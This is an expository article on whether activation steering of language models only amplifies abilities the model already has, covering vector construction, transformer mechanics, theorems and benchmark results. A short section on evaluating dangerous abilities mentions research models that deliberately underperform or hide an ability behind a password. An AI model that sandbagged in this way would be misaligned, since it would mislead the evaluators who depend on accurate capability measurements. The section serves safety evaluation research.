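# Whether Steering Only Amplifies What a Language Model Can Already Express, from Small Models to Frontier Systems

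## Steering and what "already able to express" can mean

Activation steering changes a language model's output by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activations while it generates text. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged. Researchers use steering to shift the tone, topic or language of a model's text, to test what its internal representations do, and to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. Many of them hold that a steering vector can only strengthen something the model already has and cannot give it a new ability. But "already has" can mean several things. One meaning makes the claim true by definition, and the others make it a claim that experiments can test.

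### How a vector enters the model

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network (or MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Each part adds its result to a running vector at every position, called the residual stream, rather than overwriting it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) likens the residual stream to a shared memory. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The model draws the next token from them, appends it to the text, and repeats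 the process.

Since every layer adds to the stream, an experimenter can add something too. If h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and v is the steering vector, the operation is

h' = h + αv

where the number α sets how much of v goes in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give this as the general form. The later layers process h' exactly as they would have processed h.

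The value of α alone doesn't determine how strong the steering is, because the lengths of v and h vary across models and layers. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a measure that is easier to compare across them. It scales v to length one, then multiplies it by a chosen fraction of the average activation length at that layer. With a fraction of 0.5 and an average length of 100, the added vector has length 50. This fraction is called the steering strength, and the layer and strength together are called the operating point.

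Steering at the wrong layer or strength can hide an effect. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added a "weddings" vector at different layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL and found that the effect increased until layer 6 and then declined. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) scaled working vectors up and down for nine behaviours in 18 models. At least 90% of the effect remained between 0.80 and 1.34 times the original size, but only half remained at 0.61 or 1.86 times.

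A steering vector can come from three sources. The first is a difference between activations, which gives a contrastive vector. Turner and colleagues ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, recorded the residual stream at one layer each time, and took the difference. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged such differences over many pairs of positive and negative examples of a behaviour, such as factual and hallucinated answers, which cancels much of what is specific to any one pair. They then added the result at every position after the user's prompt.

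To make a trained vector, the experimenter freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the numbers in v until the model scores better on some loss or reward. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) placed one such vector at the end of every layer and trained the set by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer to a mathematics problem.

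The remaining kind of vector comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that splits a model's activations into many features, many of which match a recognisable concept. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and that direction can serve as v. Sawant and Krejčí recount a well-known demonstration in which researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote as if it were the bridge.

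How well a steering vector works depends heavily on how it was made. Gröger and colleagues compared trained vectors with three kinds of vector extracted from activations. The trained vectors scored 0.68 for adherence to the target behaviour, while the best extracted ones scored 0.17. So the failure of one contrastive vector is poor evidence that no vector would have worked.

Steering is a newer way of adapting a model than prompting, which changes the input, or fine-tuning, which changes the weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights to a landscape of possible behaviours. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt sets the starting point, and steering bends the model's path across it. The comparison is helpful, but it partly assumes that steering can only bring out behaviours the model can already express, since a path can only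 cross ground that is already there.

### Where the claim comes from

Telling a model to think step by step raises its scores on many benchmarks, and so does showing it a few correct answers to other questions. Turner and colleagues argued that neither method gives the model extra information relevant to the task or changes the algorithm its weights implement, so the higher scores must reflect an ability the model already had but was not using. Getting a model to show such an ability is called elicitation, and they called the gap between what a model can do and what it does an "elicitation overhang". They proposed steering as another way to close it.

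They also suspected that steering could produce text that prompts can't. Their example is a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may contain machinery for both eloquence and mathematics. But none of its training text was both eloquent and mathematical, so a model that imitates the text accurately gives eloquent mathematics a very low probability, and perhaps no prompt will produce it. A steering vector might activate both kinds of machinery at once.

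The argument fits the vectors that Turner and colleagues used, which come from the model's own activations on a pair of short prompts. It applies less easily to trained vectors, because optimising v against a set of correct answers gives v information about the task. We can then no longer assume that nothing came from outside the model.

Later authors treated the hypothesis more as a description of steering. Sinii and colleagues wrote that researchers typically interpret steering vectors as "feature amplifiers rather than creators of novel behaviors". Sawant and Krejčí also call the vectors feature amplifiers, meant to strengthen, activate or suppress existing capabilities rather than teach new knowledge. They offer this as an account of what steering is and do not test it.

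The "potentiality principle" of Gröger and colleagues is the most ambitious version and has the most data behind it. They studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to a model's weights, and split the change it makes to the activations into a part common to all inputs and a part that varies with the input. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks in 18 models, the common part alone kept 85% of LoRA's gain. Removing it still left 61%, so either part alone can produce most of the gain on these tasks. They then trained the common part directly, as one constant vector per layer. Mean accuracy was 0.620 for the base models, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.746 with the vectors.

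They infer that the model already had the expertise and steering only brought it out. Part of this is hard to dispute. Steering uses the same vector for every input, so any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen model. But this doesn't show that the model would have given those answers without steering.

Gröger and colleagues also propose counting an ability as already held when a constant vector is enough to produce it on inputs the vector was not trained on, and as memorised when the gain appears only on the training items. By that standard, every vector that generalises counts as elicitation, so the claim that steering only elicits is nearly true by definition.

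The principle has content because constant vectors sometimes fail where changes to the weights succeed. Gröger and colleagues repeated their comparison at checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2-7B. After 9 billion tokens of training text, LoRA could get the model to produce at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while a constant vector could do so for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods performed equally well. In the meantime, the model had developed something that the vector depends on but could not supply.

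Arbitrary rules are a difficult case for the principle that steering only amplifies what a model can already express. The same researchers trained vectors on a letter cipher and on a lookup table of words, whose rules a model could not have learned from its earlier training. The vectors did about as well as LoRA. The researchers' explanation is that adaptation adds the table and the base model provides the ability to use one. If so, the vector adds information that the model did not already have.

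### Four readings

Much of the disagreement goes away once the claims have separate names.

1. The weights reading: steering changes none of the model's weights.
2. The representation reading: a vector can steer towards a concept only if the model already encodes that concept in its activations.
3. The output reading: steering brings out only behaviour that the unsteered model already shows, at some rate or under some prompt.
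4. The performance reading: a steered model solves nothing that the unsteered model could not solve with many samples or its best prompt.

The weights reading is true by definition, but little follows from it. Turner and colleagues compare steering vectors to "virtual bias terms", a bias being a constant that a layer adds to its output. Anyone could save a steering vector in the model file as an extra bias and call the result a fine-tuned model, and the outputs would be the same. One vector per layer adds about 40,000 numbers to Qwen2.5-1.5B, and whether those numbers give the model a new ability cannot depend on which file they are stored in.

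The representation reading rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. On this view, a concept without a direction cannot be steered. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) states that no steering method can work where the residual stream does not yet represent the concept. Even if this is right, steering could still produce behaviour that the unsteered model never shows. In the poets and mathematicians example, the model encodes both ingredients, and steering may combine them in a way that no prompt would.

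Most people seem to have the output reading in mind, and it needs the most care. The wedding experiment clearly supports it, because steering made an existing behaviour much more common. About 2% of completions from unsteered GPT-2-XL contained wedding-related words, compared with more than 90% when the vector was applied at its best layer. The 2% is the base rate, meaning how often the unsteered model shows a behaviour on a given prompt.

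A base rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. If the prompt had been the opening of a wedding speech, the rate would have been close to 100% without a vector. The output reading therefore includes the words "or under some prompt", which make it difficult to refute because nobody can try every prompt.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under practical assumptions that, almost surely, no prompt produces the same internal state as steering. Prompts are countable, so they can produce only countably many states in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of those states will practically never produce another. The result covers contrastive vectors. Even a vector built to match a prompt's state at one token position loses the match at the next. The theorem may not settle whether steering only amplifies what a model can already express.

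Mishra and colleagues conclude that no prompt produces the steered behaviour. That is right if "behaviour" means the exact internal state, but it does not follow for text. Many different internal states lead to the same next token, so a prompt could produce the steered model's words through a different state. The theorem therefore does not settle the output reading, which concerns the words.

There is a further difficulty with "at some rate". Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, however small. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is above zero too. Taken literally, then, every model already shows every behaviour, and the output reading can never be false. Suppose a proof runs to 200 tokens and the model gives each needed token a probability of one half. The chance of the whole proof is about 6 in 10^61. Nobody would call that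 an ability. (Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before they draw one, which sets some probabilities to exactly zero. "Could it ever?" would then depend on a sampling setting.)

So the output reading needs a threshold for how often a behaviour must appear. One workable rule is to count a behaviour as already present if it appears at least once in, say, 10,000 samples from a stated set of prompts. Any such number is a choice, but choosing one makes the claim testable.

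The performance reading has a standard tool for this purpose, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts (p = 0.01), the chance that 256 samples all fail is 0.99^256, or about 0.08, so pass@256 is about 0.92. Someone who drew a single sample would probably conclude that the model cannot solve the problem. If a steering vector then raised p to 0.9, it would seem to have added a new ability, when it had only reduced the need for a few hundred samples.

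By the same arithmetic, a run of failures is weak evidence that p is zero. If 256 samples contain no correct answer, p could still be as high as about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. If p were one in a million, pass@256 would be below 0.03%, so the data would almost always look the same as if p were zero.

Average scores can also be misleading. Two models could both have a mean accuracy of 1% on a hundred problems, but one solves every problem 1% of the time, while the other always solves one problem and never solves the remaining 99. The first model's pass@256 is 0.92. The second's is 0.01, and more samples would not raise it. If steering raised both models' accuracy to 50%, it could be amplifying solutions the first model already produces, but the second would have to solve at least 49 problems it never solved before. A test therefore has to measure accuracy on each problem separately.

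Guessing can also make pass@k misleading. On a question with four options, blind guessing gives p = 0.25 and pass@16 of 0.99. Several of the tasks that Gröger and colleagues used have a fixed set of answers (BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions), and on such tasks the unsteered model will reach nearly every correct answer within a few samples, whatever its ability. Their rise from 0.620 to 0.746 is good evidence about what a constant vector can do, but it is almost no evidence about the performance reading, which needs to be tested on problems whose answers are hard to guess.

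### What hangs on the answer

This matters to people who measure dangerous abilities, because a model may know how to help someone make a weapon without showing it. Researchers have built models like this to practise on. *Activation Flow* (2026) describes some that deliberately underperform because of a prompt or fine-tuning, and others that keep an ability locked behind a password until fine-tuning on correct demonstrations brings it out. Researchers know that these models have the ability, but they don't know this about an ordinary model. If steering an ordinary model succeeds, they have to rule out that the vector supplied the ability before they can conclude that the weights held it.

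A model can also lack knowledge entirely. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models did not acquire the knowledge, whereas attempts to remove such knowledge after training may only suppress it. Steering would help distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge, but again only if the vectors cannot add the knowledge themselves.

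Access also matters, because anyone who holds a model's weights can add a vector to its activations, while someone using it through a chat window can only write prompts. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating a successful steering attack as proof that a chat user could do the same. For that user, the relevant quantity is the behaviour's base rate under prompts, and even a very low rate can matter. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries will probably not show up in a test of a thousand, but a service that answers ten million queries a day would produce it about ten times daily. Barez and colleagues cite work that estimates such rates by extrapolating from small samples to up to a thousand times as many queries.

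Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, and researchers disagree about whether this creates new abilities or strengthens old ones. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that trained vectors alone account for a large part of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Treating this result as evidence that the models already had these abilities means assuming that vectors only amplify existing ones, which the group's earlier paper calls a "working assumption".

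If the claim is true, it limits how far people can control a model's behaviour by steering. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) points out that users will need vectors precisely for behaviours that models rarely produce on their own. Even apart from that limit, its experiments give some reason for caution. For every behaviour tested, a vector's effect varied widely from one input to the next, and on some inputs the vector pushed the model the wrong way.

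## What an added vector can change inside a transformer

One way to test whether steering only amplifies what a model can already express is to trace what each part of the network does with the added vector. Here v includes the factor α, so a layer that would have received h now receives h + v.

### The readout

In its last step, a transformer compares h with a fixed vector u_t for each token t in the vocabulary. The result, u_t · h, is the token's logit, its score before softmax. If v enters after the last layer, the logit becomes u_t · h + u_t · v. The added part depends on the token but not on the text so far. The odds of any token s against any token t therefore change by the factor

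exp((u_s − u_t) · v)

which is the same after every text.

This is amplification in the plainest sense. If a token has a probability of one in a thousand and v raises its logit by 5 relative to all the others, its odds grow 148-fold and its probability rises to about 13%. Raising the logit by 10 instead would bring the probability to about 96%.

Even such a simple change can greatly change a test score. Suppose a model always gives "yes" a higher logit than "no", by 3 when "yes" is correct and by 1 when "no" is correct. If we always take the most likely token, the model answers "yes" to every question. A vector that lowers the logit of "yes" by 2 relative to "no" makes every answer correct. But the model already had the information, and sampling without steering would have revealed it, because the model answers "no" 27% of the time when "no" is correct and 5% of the time when "yes" is correct.

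A vector v added at an earlier layer also reaches the readout, because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves what is already there. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the effect on the logits into the direct contribution of v and a remainder, which covers everything the later layers do differently because of v. The direct contribution can only amplify what the model can already express, so anything new has to come from the remainder.

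Most models normalise the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard length before each attention and MLP part and again before the readout. Because of this, v has less effect where h is long. It also means that as v grows, h becomes negligible beside it, and the model approaches the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt. So if steering can produce a new ability, it must do so at moderate strengths.

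### The MLP

A neuron in a simple MLP computes φ(w · h + b), where w holds its weights, b is its bias and φ is an activation function. ReLU, a common choice for φ, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Adding a steering vector v to h changes the neuron's output to φ(w · h + w · v + b), which shifts its threshold by w · v. A neuron that output zero on every ordinary text can then become active, and its output will vary with the text even though v stays the same.

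Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated version, in which one linear projection of h passes through φ and then multiplies a second projection. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small added vector changes both projections, and that the effect of each change depends on how active the other projection already is. A constant vector therefore has a different effect on each text, even when it is too small to switch any neuron on or off.

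### Attention

Let x_i be the residual stream at position i. An attention head scores how relevant an earlier position j is to position i as x_iᵀMx_j, where M is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Softmax turns the scores for all j into attention weights that add up to one. If v is present at every position, the score becomes

(x_i + v)ᵀM(x_j + v) = x_iᵀMx_j + x_iᵀMv + vᵀMx_j + vᵀMv

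Adding the same number to every score leaves a softmax unchanged. The terms x_iᵀMv and vᵀMv do not depend on j, so they cancel, which leaves

x_iᵀMx_j + vᵀMx_j

The new term, vᵀMx_j, raises or lowers the head's attention score for each token by the same amount whichever position is attending. For example, a vector could make a head attend more to numerals. The vector also shifts what the head copies from each token, but since the attention weights add up to one, this only adds a constant to the head's output.

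Suppose the attention score for "dog" is 1 higher than the score for "cat" at position A, and 1 lower at position B. Adding a vector changes the difference between the two scores by the same amount at both positions, so no added vector can reverse both orderings. Fine-tuning could reverse both by changing M.

The cancellation is exact only under the conditions above, and real models depart from them in three ways.

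- **Position of the vector.** Rimsky and colleagues added v only after the user's prompt. The terms x_iᵀMv and vᵀMv then apply to the steered tokens but not to the prompt, so they no longer cancel. The current token's content can now affect how much the head attends to the prompt compared with the answer so far.
- **Normalisation.** The model divides each x_j + v by its own length. Where these lengths differ, a little of x_iᵀMv survives. The original scores also shrink. If v is at right angles to the stream and half as long, they fall by a fifth, which spreads attention more evenly.
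- **Rotary position encoding.** Most current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so M varies with the distance between i and j. The term x_iᵀMv then varies with distance too, and the current token's content can influence how far back the head looks.

None of these gives the head a new way to match one token's content against another's. Only x_iᵀMx_j matches content between tokens, and in the layer where v is added, steering can only rescale it.

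Researchers who want only the fixed preference can add a vector to a head's queries alone. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) shows that this adds a single term to the attention scores, whereas steering the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs.

The limit no longer holds in later layers, because the MLPs have responded to v differently at each position, shifting the residual stream at position i by its own amount, d_i. The next head computes (x_i + d_i)ᵀM(x_j + d_j), which contains terms such as d_iᵀMd_j that depend on the content of both positions. A constant vector can therefore lead to new attention patterns in these layers, but only through the frozen MLPs' responses to it.

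### A network that gains a new function

The MLP is the natural place to look for a new ability because it turns a constant added vector into a change that varies with the input. A unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that fires when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5 computes AND, because it fires only when both inputs are 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it compute OR, because it then fires when at least one input is 1. No threshold makes it compute XOR (exactly one input is 1), because a sum of 2 exceeds any threshold that a sum of 1 exceeds.

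A network with two such units behaves differently. Let h1 fire when x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, let h2 fire when x1 + x2 exceeds 2.5, and let the output be 1 when h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5. The sum never exceeds 2, so h2 never fires and the network computes OR. Lowering the threshold of h2 to 1.5 gives this:

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 before | Output before | h2 after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
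| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network now computes XOR, which it had never done before.

This works because only one threshold moved. A vector added to x1 and x2 would shift both units equally, because both receive the same sum, and no equal shift produces XOR. A steering vector can produce XOR only if the units receive different inputs. Suppose a third coordinate, x3, is 0 on every ordinary input, and h2 receives x1 + x2 + x3 while h1 receives only x1 + x2. Then adding the vector (0, 0, 1) turns OR into XOR.

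The weights reading still holds, since no weight has changed. The output reading fails because the unsteered network always outputs 1 on the input (1, 1), so the base rate of the correct XOR answer is zero. The performance reading fails for the same reason, because even a thousand samples would all give the same wrong answer.

Whether the representation reading holds depends on what counts as encoding a concept. Before steering, (0, 1) and (1, 1) produce the same hidden state, so later layers cannot distinguish them. No direction in the input space separates the inputs where XOR is true from those where it is false, either. If the concept is XOR, the network did not encode it and the reading fails. The network did encode x1 and x2, and h2 already had the right weights, so a defender could argue that this is enough. But then "already has" would cover anything that some vector could produce,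 and no experiment could count against the claim.

### Theorems on both sides

The best-known argument for a limit concerns prefix-tuning, which freezes a model's weights and trains a few extra vectors placed before the input at every layer. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved that such a prefix cannot change the relative attention a head gives to the input tokens. If position i gives a share a of its attention to a one-vector prefix, its attention to every input token is multiplied by 1 − a, and the head's output becomes a mixture of its old output and a fixed vector. The theorem does not apply directly to steering vectors, because they can change relative attention through vᵀMx_j.

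To illustrate the limit, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, single-head transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. When they then tried to teach it descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and a prefix of one vector reached 0%.

They also trained a model on four tasks without indicating which one to do: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit, and adding two. Without a prefix, the model did each task about a quarter of the time. With a prefix for one task, it did that task at least 90% of the time. They suggest that the model works out all four answers in parallel and the prefix biases which one it gives, as the amplification claim describes.

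In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, however, a prefix could elicit a combination the model had never seen, sorting the digits and then adding one. Accuracy on this task was 0% without a prefix and 93% with one. On a task that needed different skills, replacing each digit by the number of times it occurs, accuracy with a prefix was 1%. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can elicit and combine skills but cannot teach new ones.

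The combined task, however, is hard to explain under the output reading. Accuracy rose from 0% without the prefix to 93% with it, so the prefix produced behaviour that the model had not shown in the test, much like the eloquent mathematics that Turner and colleagues imagined. Many more samples without the prefix might have included a few correct answers, but amplifying skills is clearly different from amplifying behaviour.

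The counting task also raises a doubt about the explanation. LoRA reached 92% on it, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters reached 0%. But the researchers applied LoRA only to the MLPs and left the attention matrices unchanged. LoRA must therefore have worked by changing what the MLPs passed to later attention layers. A steering vector also acts through the MLPs, though with far less freedom, so a fixed M is not in itself an obstacle to learning the task.

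These results all come from very small models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far they apply to large ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes substantially change attention patterns in real language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. Performance was still poor, so changing a model's attention isn't enough to give it a skill.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument for limits in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a trained network as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with expectations drawn from its training tasks and updates them as it reads. A prompt is then evidence, which can point the predictor to the right task if training covered something suitable. For some tasks, however, no prompt is good enough and only changing the weights will work. It is doubtful that this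 argument covers steering, because Mishra and colleagues proved that steering puts a model in internal states that no prompt produces, so it need not act like evidence.

However, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that one attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function, given the right prefix. Each prefix vector stores the function's value at one point, and the head interpolates between the points nearest to the input. Petrov (2025) explains in the thesis *Universal In-context Approximation* that this is compatible with the earlier limit because the input tokens attend to the description of the function in the prefix, so the way they attend to one another doesn't have to change.

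For functions on a sphere of dimension m, the proof allows the prefix length to grow as ε^(−10−14m−4m²), where ε is the permitted error. At m = 8, the smallest case it covers, halving the error multiplies the bound by about 10^114. The required length may be much shorter, since Petrov says the bound may not be tight. The theorem also needs weights constructed for the purpose, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. *Ask, and it shall be given* goes further and proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function given the right prompt, but this too only shows that such a transformer exists.

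Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions when given a suitable prompt. The prompt consists of vectors that they calculate for each function by solving linear equations, without any training. All the information about the function is in the prompt, so the random network did not already have these abilities. Steering is more limited because a steering vector supplies only one fixed set of numbers per layer, whereas a prompt can supply many vectors at different positions and let the network attend to whichever it needs.

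The theorem closest to steering is in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024). Williams, Ryoo and colleagues fixed all the weights of a one-hidden-layer network at random values and trained only the biases. They proved that for any given continuous function, if the network is wide enough, then with probability as close to one as desired, some choice of biases makes the network approximate that function. The idea is that a huge random network will contain, by chance, a small group of units that computes nearly the right function, and the biases switch every other unit off.

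The proof uses enormously wide networks, but much narrower ones worked in the experiments. Williams and colleagues took one random network with 32,000 hidden units and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image-classification tasks. On most tasks, it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size, with 32,000 trained parameters instead of about 25 million. However, in a recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself, trained biases could produce a target oscillation only if the random weights were large enough.

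### Can the claim be a theorem?

It is impossible to prove that an added vector only amplifies existing abilities in every transformer, because an MLP could contain the XOR network. Nor can we prove that vectors can always add abilities. Petrov and colleagues point out that if an MLP's weights erase all information about the input, no prefix can restore it, and the same is true of a vector. The claim that steering only amplifies therefore has to be about the weights that training produces, and only experiments can show whether it is true.

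Training plausibly makes steering more likely to amplify existing behaviour than to add new behaviour. The XOR network gained its new function because h2 had exactly the right weights while never firing. Training would rarely produce such a unit, because a ReLU neuron that never fires on the training data receives no gradient from it to push its weights towards anything useful. The useful components of a trained model are mostly ones it already uses on some text, so a vector that activates them will tend to bring out familiar behaviour.

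However, the argument has two gaps. A vector can activate existing mechanisms in a new combination, as the prefix did for sorting and adding one. Williams and colleagues also show that a wide enough network can contain useful units by chance.

Width therefore counts against the amplification claim, but less for a steering vector than their theorem suggests. In their network each hidden unit has its own bias, while a steering vector shifts all the thresholds in an MLP together. Suppose the residual stream has 1,000 coordinates and the MLP has 4,000 neurons. For a single input, separate biases could produce any of the 2^4,000 patterns of active and silent neurons, while a vector could produce at most about 2^3,240. That is a tiny fraction of the total, and the pattern needed to isolate one lucky group of units will usually be missing.

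In a wider model, v has more coordinates and more neurons to act on, so the theory doesn't predict that steering becomes more limited as models grow. But larger models can do more without steering, which leaves fewer tasks on which a new ability could show up.

### Steering compared with changing the weights

If steering could reproduce fine-tuning exactly, the two would have the same limits. Adila and colleagues show that they are closely related for small changes. Fine-tuning an MLP's input weights from W to W + ΔW changes each neuron's input by ΔW · h, where h is the MLP's input. Steering changes it by W · Δh, where Δh is what steering adds to h. These changes can match, but ΔW · h varies with the text, so an exact match requires Δh to vary too, which a fixed vector cannot do.

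They also asked where in a layer steering comes closest to fine-tuning. A vector added just after the MLP can imitate changes to the MLP's output weights, but one added just before it cannot. The best place they found is later still, after the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream. In their measurements, the MLP supplied only 40 to 70% of the size of the combined output, so an intervention computed from the MLP's output alone misses much of what fine-tuning changes. The choice between the last two places matters only when the added vector depends on the activations there, because adding a fixed vector before or after the sum gives the same total.

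At this best location, steering came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training about 0.04% as many parameters. This method uses a small trained network that takes h and computes a different addition for each input, so the result is not evidence about fixed steering vectors. Adila and colleagues also tested fixed vectors, one at every layer. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning over six benchmarks, in percentage points, with LoRA for comparison.

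| Model | Fixed vectors, share of parameters | Difference | LoRA, share of parameters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.003% | −2.6 | 0.45% | −2.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.003% | −4.7 | 0.45% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.003% | −3.4 | 0.41% | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001% | −1.7 | 0.26% | +0.1 |

On the smallest Llama model, fixed vectors nearly match LoRA with 150 times fewer trained parameters. This agrees with Gröger and colleagues' finding that keeping only the part of LoRA's effect common to all inputs preserves most of its gain. It is weaker evidence that the vectors added anything new to the model, because four of the six benchmarks have a fixed set of answers from which a model can guess.

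The largest loss was on ListOps, where the model must compute the result of long nested operations on lists of digits. Fixed vectors left Qwen3-4B 11.8 points behind full fine-tuning. The task depends heavily on attention between distant tokens, where the derivation above predicts that a constant vector will work poorly. But the loss was under 3 points on Llama-3.1-8B, so either that model already attended in roughly the right way or its later layers made better use of the vector.

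Adila and colleagues prove that in a simplified layer, input-dependent steering and changes to the MLP's output weights can each do something the other cannot. Steering can rescale what the residual stream already carries, while changing the weights can adjust the MLP's contribution separately. Training steering together with LoRA, a fine-tuning method, helped in some cases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma-3-1B scored 24.4% with both, 23.8% with the best LoRA and 21.6% with steering alone. But on Winogrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, Llama-3.2-1B scored lower with both (59.3%) than with LoRA alone (64.3%).

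## Whether the concept must already be represented in the model

If the representation reading is right, steering towards a concept should fail when the model does not encode that concept. To test this, researchers need a way to detect a concept in a model without steering towards it.

### Reading answers from the middle layers

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa uses a technique called the logit lens to measure how accessible a concept is at a given layer. The logit lens takes the output matrix, which normally produces token scores after the last layer, and applies it at a middle layer. Billa's accessibility score for a layer is the share of prompts for which the right token scores highest in the whole vocabulary.

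Billa also trained a nonlinear probe, a small network that adjusts the activations before they reach the output matrix. If the probe produces the right answer and the logit lens does not, the activations contain the information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode directly. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the probe got 88% of simple arithmetic problems right and the logit lens got none right.

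To compare concepts fairly, Billa wrote 25 families of prompts in a common format, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For each family, Billa computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activations on prompts with the second answer from the average on prompts with the first. Billa then added this vector to the activations on the second group of prompts and measured how much the probability of the first answer rose.

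Across 24 of these families and five models, the rank correlation between a concept's best score at any layer and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. A rank correlation of 1 would mean both measures put the concepts in the same order. Here are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Possible answers | Best accessibility score | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| plant / animal | 0.49 | 0.04 |
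| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| metal / wood | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| even / odd | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| solid / liquid | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| natural / artificial | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Continents steer as the score predicts, and in Llama-3.1-8B the vector raised the target's probability by as much as 0.77. Billa contrasts them with parity (whether a number is even or odd), which hardly steers at all. The score doesn't explain this difference well. Billa's introduction gives parity a score of 0.02, but the full results for Gemma-2-2B give 0.27, which is higher than the score for "solid" and "liquid", a pair that steers well. A better explanation is that when the parity vector itself is passed through the output matrix, more than 13,000 tokens rank above "odd". The vector separates even numbers from odd ones but does not point towards the word the model would have to write.

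This may also explain why the overall correlation is so high. Billa argues that the model's readout is roughly linear, so a vector's effect depends on which tokens it favours when multiplied by the output matrix. This direct contribution to the logits can only amplify. In Gemma, one of the families Billa followed layer by layer, the score stayed at zero for about the first 60% of layers, and steering worked only near the end, where few layers remain to do anything new with the vector. The experiment is therefore good evidence about vectors that push a particular answer, but much weaker evidence about vectors that change how later layers compute one.

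The lowest-scoring concepts also strengthen the correlation. Nine of the 25 families scored below 0.02 on Gemma-2-2B, and steering had almost no effect on the eight that Billa could measure. Among families that scored above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the five models but stayed above 0.8 on the other three.

A model that scores zero on a concept may still represent it. Gemma-2-2B scored zero on "dangerous" and "safe", but a model trained on so much text very likely encodes something about danger. More likely, it would have continued those prompts with other words. Billa found that the score closely follows the model's own accuracy, so a low score may only show that the model doesn't give the expected answer to that prompt.

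### Three regimes

From these measurements, Billa distinguishes three regimes.

1. The model does not represent the concept, so even the nonlinear probe fails. No steering method can work.
2. The model represents the concept, but not in line with its output matrix, so the probe succeeds and the logit lens fails. A simple difference vector does not work, though a sparse autoencoder feature might.
3. The concept lines up with the output matrix, and a simple difference vector works.

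The third regime has the best support. In one demonstration, Billa took prompts whose answer is London and steered Gemma-2-2B towards Paris. Steering at layer 22, where the score was above zero, made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13, where the score was zero. The failure at layer 13 also fits the second regime, but Billa did not test whether sparse autoencoder features would have worked there.

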